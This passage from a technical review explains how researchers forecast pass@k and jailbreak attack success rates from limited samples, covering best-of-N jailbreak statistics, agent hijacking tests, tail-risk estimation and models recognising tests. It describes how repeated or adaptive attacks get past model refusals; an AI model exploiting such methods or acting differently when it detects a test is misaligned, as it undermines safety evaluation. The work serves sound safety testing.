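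On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Kazdan and colleagues did not use as a test set, the forecast failure rate is about 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems was solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a success rate above 0.2. A beta distribution that fits the easy problems gives almost no probability to a success rate as low as the hard one's. By squared error on pass@k, this is still the best of the four forecasts, because the forecast of 0.99999 is very close to the actual value of 0.998. Whether the forecast is good depends on whether the evaluator cares about the remaining failures.

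Dynamic sampling would find the hard problem in few attempts. The others need at most five attempts each on average, so more than 7,000 of the same 8,128 attempts would remain. But a single beta distribution would still have to describe all 127 problems. Singh and Singh argue more generally that extra attempts at hard problems cannot by themselves determine pass@k at large k, and that an evaluator should test the sampling rule and the assumed distribution together.

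*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Gustavo Tironi, Felipe Maia Polo and Diego Mesquita, November 2026) is the largest test of the estimator on newer models. It uses 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per problem, and samples uniformly throughout. The paper groups the combinations into 80 from mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025 (Trace), 20 from competitions of 2025 and 2026 (Math), and four that use 3,600 graduate-level questions (GPQA). The table gives the average error of pass@60, in percentage points, for the paper's beta mixtures and two other methods, measured against the estimate from all 80 attempts.

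| Collection | Problems per benchmark | Raw rates, 5 attempts | Beta mixture, 5 attempts | Beta mixture, 60 attempts | Direct estimate, 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Math | 30–53 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Putting the raw rate s/b into the formula for pass@k is a weak forecasting method. With five attempts per problem, the mixture cut that method's error by more than half on the competition problems and by a factor of eleven on GPQA. Once the number of attempts reaches k, the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues is more accurate than the mixture, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case. Part of its advantage arises because the reference applies the same estimator to the same attempts plus 20 more.

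In practice, this was mostly a test of a single beta distribution. The researchers chose the number of components by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, and 95% of all fits had one component. With five attempts per problem, every GPQA fit had one component, but this is weak evidence that one beta is the right shape, because five attempts give little information about it. With 35 or more attempts, three quarters of the GPQA fits had two or more components. The single beta was still accurate to within two points at k = 60, but that is only a twelvefold extrapolation from five attempts.

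*Few Trials, Many Metrics* also gives confidence intervals, which show how much the number of problems matters. For 20 models on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the 95% intervals from five attempts were on average 25 points wide for pass@60, and 25 to 30 points wide across the paper's three measures of repeated success. More attempts would not narrow them much. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show for the average single-attempt success rate over m problems with b attempts each, the variance is

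(τ² + v/b) / m,

where τ² is the variance of p between problems and v is the average of p·(1 − p). Raising b shrinks only the second term. The same reasoning applies to pass@k. If the problems' own values of pass@60 have a standard deviation of 0.35, then 30 problems give an interval 25 points wide even when the evaluator knows every p exactly.

These intervals apply to forecasts for the wider population of similar problems. An evaluator who cares only about the 30 problems in the test set faces less uncertainty, which helps explain why all the intervals for AIME 2025 contained the reference. With five attempts at each of the 3,600 GPQA questions, the intervals for one model averaged 2.7 points wide.

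## Forecasting rare and harmful model behaviour

In safety testing, pass@k becomes ASR@k, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in k attempts. At large k, this share depends on the requests that the model almost always refuses, and a test with one attempt per request provides very little information about those.

### Why developers and regulators want the number

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. They first took each model's most predictable answer to each request, then drew 10,000 random samples per request. An automated judge scored the outputs.

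| Model | Harmful answer in one output | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe on one output, but they differ by ten points after 10,000 samples. Repetition can also have a large effect with far fewer attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five malicious tasks that an attacker tries to make an AI agent carry out. The attacker's average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

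Kazdan and colleagues see both developers and regulators as users of their forecasts because companies now serve hundreds of millions of people. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, it will produce one a day on average. A test of 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A developer has to decide on a release before real traffic arrives, and a regulator who wants to compare models cannot pay for millions of attempts on each.

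### The same fit applied to jailbreaks

The closest safety application comes from Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the same beta-binomial model to jailbreak attempts, in a method they call SABER. They differ from Kazdan and colleagues in the last step. At large k, the failure rate is roughly a constant times k^(−α). Dividing its value at k by its value at b, the number of attempts already made per request, removes the constant and gives

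ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@b)·(b/k)^α.

The evaluator measures ASR@b directly and needs the fit only to estimate α. If attacks succeeded on 40% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70%. Anchoring the curve to a measured point corrects its height when the beta distribution fits imperfectly, but an error in α still gives it the wrong slope.

Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini with two automated judges, which makes 12 combinations, using 159 requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. They made 10,000 attempts per request and forecast ASR@1000 from a random 100 of them. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 and a later passage 1.8, but the 12 errors in its main table do average 1.66.)

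That baseline is easy to beat, because it puts each request's raw success rate into the formula for pass@k and so forecasts zero for any request without a success. The 2024 regression in its original form would be a more useful comparison, but Kazdan and colleagues did not test it. Feng and colleagues did, and they report that the anchored forecast was more accurate from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. They show these results only as a chart. Both are fivefold extrapolations, so how well the original formula performs over longer ones is still an open question.

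Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge a general tendency to underestimate. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in safety work. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% for a measured rate of 88.6%. In half of the combinations, however, the measured rate was above 97%, so those forecasts could not have been much too high.

Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can also mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than the attack of Hughes and colleagues at k = 1, but by k = 15 the attack of Hughes and colleagues had the higher success rate.

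| Attack | α | β | Average p under the fit | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0.37 | 2.14 | 0.15 | 93% |

ADV-LLM has the higher average success rate on a single attempt, but its smaller α means many more requests almost never succeed. An evaluator who compared the attacks on one attempt each would wrongly conclude that ADV-LLM is the greater threat when an attacker can try many times.

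One can also turn the formula round and ask how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% of requests would get through after 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, where the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Such predictions become fragile over longer distances, because cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is a factor of 100 if α is 0.5 and 10,000 if α is 0.25. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α means fast-growing risk, but their own formula implies the reverse.)

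Their simulations suggest that a test should prioritise using many requests over making many attempts at each. With 10,000 attempts in total and a true α of 0.4, they estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

### New requests instead of repeated attempts

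Most users of a deployed model send different requests rather than repeating one, and a developer may want to know how likely it is that at least one of these requests will produce a harmful output. This probability can differ greatly from ASR@k. With α = 0.2 and β = 20, as in the earlier example, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request have a 30% chance of at least one success, while one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen requests has a 63% chance. The second figure is higher because the attempts can't all fall on a single request that almost never succeeds.

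Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mainly at Anthropic, address this second situation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They forecast how large p, which they call the elicitation probability, will be for the most dangerous of many new queries. Their method depends on the opposite end of the difficulty distribution from Kazdan and colleagues' method, because a few queries with unusually high p can account for most of the risk.

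Jones and colleagues measure p for each query in a small sample and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls linearly as that score increases. The researchers fit this line using the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for instance, they can estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed.

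In their main tests, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To limit the computation, they usually defined the behaviour as one specific harmful sentence, whose probability a model's developer can calculate without sampling any responses. This let them work with values of p too small to detect by repeated sampling.

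The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

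A specific sentence is a narrow measure of harm. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. When the highest p was below 0.5 in the small sample but above 0.5 in the large one, the forecast predicted the change 75% of the time. They also tested multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, varying the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. On these questions, the forecast's average error in the highest p was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

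A developer can use the beta-binomial forecast to estimate what share of known requests would get through if people kept trying each one, and the forecast of Jones and colleagues to estimate how bad the worst of many new queries will be. A weakness of the second forecast is that ten queries determine the whole line, and another sample could give a different ten. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, always with new queries from the same source as the old ones.

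### When no attempt succeeds

The beta-binomial method cannot give a useful forecast when every observed attempt fails, which is the case that matters most for a well-defended model. If the evaluator makes b attempts at each request and all of them fail, each request contributes the factor B(α, β + b)/B(α, β) to the likelihood. This factor is the product of (β+j)/(α+β+j) for j from 0 to b − 1. For any value of β, every term rises towards 1 as α falls towards 0, so maximum likelihood pushes α to 0. The forecast for k attempts is 1 minus the same product with k terms, so it goes to zero for every k. The anchored forecast of Feng and colleagues also goes to zero, because ASR@b is 0 and (b/k)^α tends to 1.

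In practice, a computer search stops at the lower limit the programmer set for α, and any small risk it produces reflects that limit. Dynamic sampling cannot help either, because when every request has zero successes, the rule gives them all the same number of attempts.

A confidence bound is more honest here. If one request has failed n times in a row, the largest p that still gives such a run a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It extends to a test set with the same number of attempts at each request. If n is now the total number of failures, the highest pass@k compatible with the data at the same level occurs when all requests are equally hard, and is

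1 − 0.05^(k/n).

For 100 requests with 100 failed attempts each, n is 10,000.

| Attempts (k) | Beta-binomial forecast | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 95% |

The true values may be far below the bound, but the data cannot establish that. The data also provide almost no information about k = 10,000, where the fitted model predicts perfect safety. The bound covers only these 100 requests. Even if about 3% of requests in the wider population they came from succeeded every time, a random sample of 100 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them.

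A single success in the 10,000 attempts raises the forecast for 1,000 attempts from 0 to 9.5%, because α and β then grow without limit and the fit gives every request p = 0.0001. An evaluator with so few successes should report the bound or an interval alongside any fitted curve.

Even with more successes, the forecasts remain untested where p is very small. Kazdan and colleagues point out that they cannot measure p below 0.0001 with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, and that leading laboratories need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. They add that power-law fits may be more viable for laboratories, which can generate many more samples. This is plausible because their strongest objection to regression was that the curve at small k may not yet follow its final power law. But regression also needs successes, because the logarithm of a success rate of zero is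 undefined.

A laboratory with access to a model's internals can estimate small values of p with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. They then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated values of p around 0.0001 from 500 samples. They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so their evidence doesn't extend to values of p much below 0.0001.

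### Attackers, test requests and judges

The assumption of independent attempts with a fixed p excludes attackers who learn from failures, and CAISI's tests give an idea of how much this can matter. CAISI staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks against one model and tried them on held-out tasks. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. No curve fitted to the old attack's results could have predicted that increase. ASR@k therefore describes an attacker who keeps using one method, and a more inventive attacker may do much better.

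Feng and colleagues stress that α and β belong to a particular set of requests and a particular attack, and would change with either. Comparing fitted values across these papers therefore requires checking which requests each one used, especially as one of the main test sets is probably mislabelled. Kazdan and colleagues call their jailbreak prompts AdvBench, but they took the data from Hughes and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe prompts from that source as 159 items from HarmBench. Feng and colleagues also cite Hughes and colleagues for their choice of 159 HarmBench requests.

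Benchmarks of harmful requests don't measure how often real users send them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software environment closely enough.

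Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But realism does not make rare events easier to find. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If it did not appear, the rule of three would only put its rate below about three in a million, which is 30 times the actual rate.

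Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rarer events by generating prompts from an artificial distribution and moving in steps towards more extreme behaviour. They multiply the probabilities of the steps, each large enough to measure. They caution that the result is a controlled reference measure, not an estimate of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

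The automated judge's errors matter more as k grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. A request that the model always refuses then has an apparent p of 0.001, and its apparent success rate at k = 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Because no request can have an apparent p below 0.001, the left tail of the distribution of p disappears, and the measured curve climbs towards 100% even if the model never does anything harmful.

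Missed detections cause much less error. A judge that misses half of the harmful outputs halves every p. At large k, this has nearly the same effect as halving the number of attempts, which raises the apparent failure rate by only about 30% when α = 0.4.

False alarms probably do not explain most of Angell and colleagues' results. If their judge had flagged harmless outputs at the same rate for every request, a rate of 0.002% would account for all of Olmo 3 7B's 17.9%. The false-alarm rate on that model's outputs therefore can't have been higher than 0.002%, although it may have been higher on other models' outputs.

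In Feng and colleagues' tests, ASR@1000 differed between the two judges by 4.1 points on average and by 9.6 points in one case, while the average forecasting error was 1.66 points. Improving the judge may therefore help more than improving the fit. When harmful outputs are rare, people can read every output the judge flags. Even a million attempts with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce only about 1,000 false alarms.
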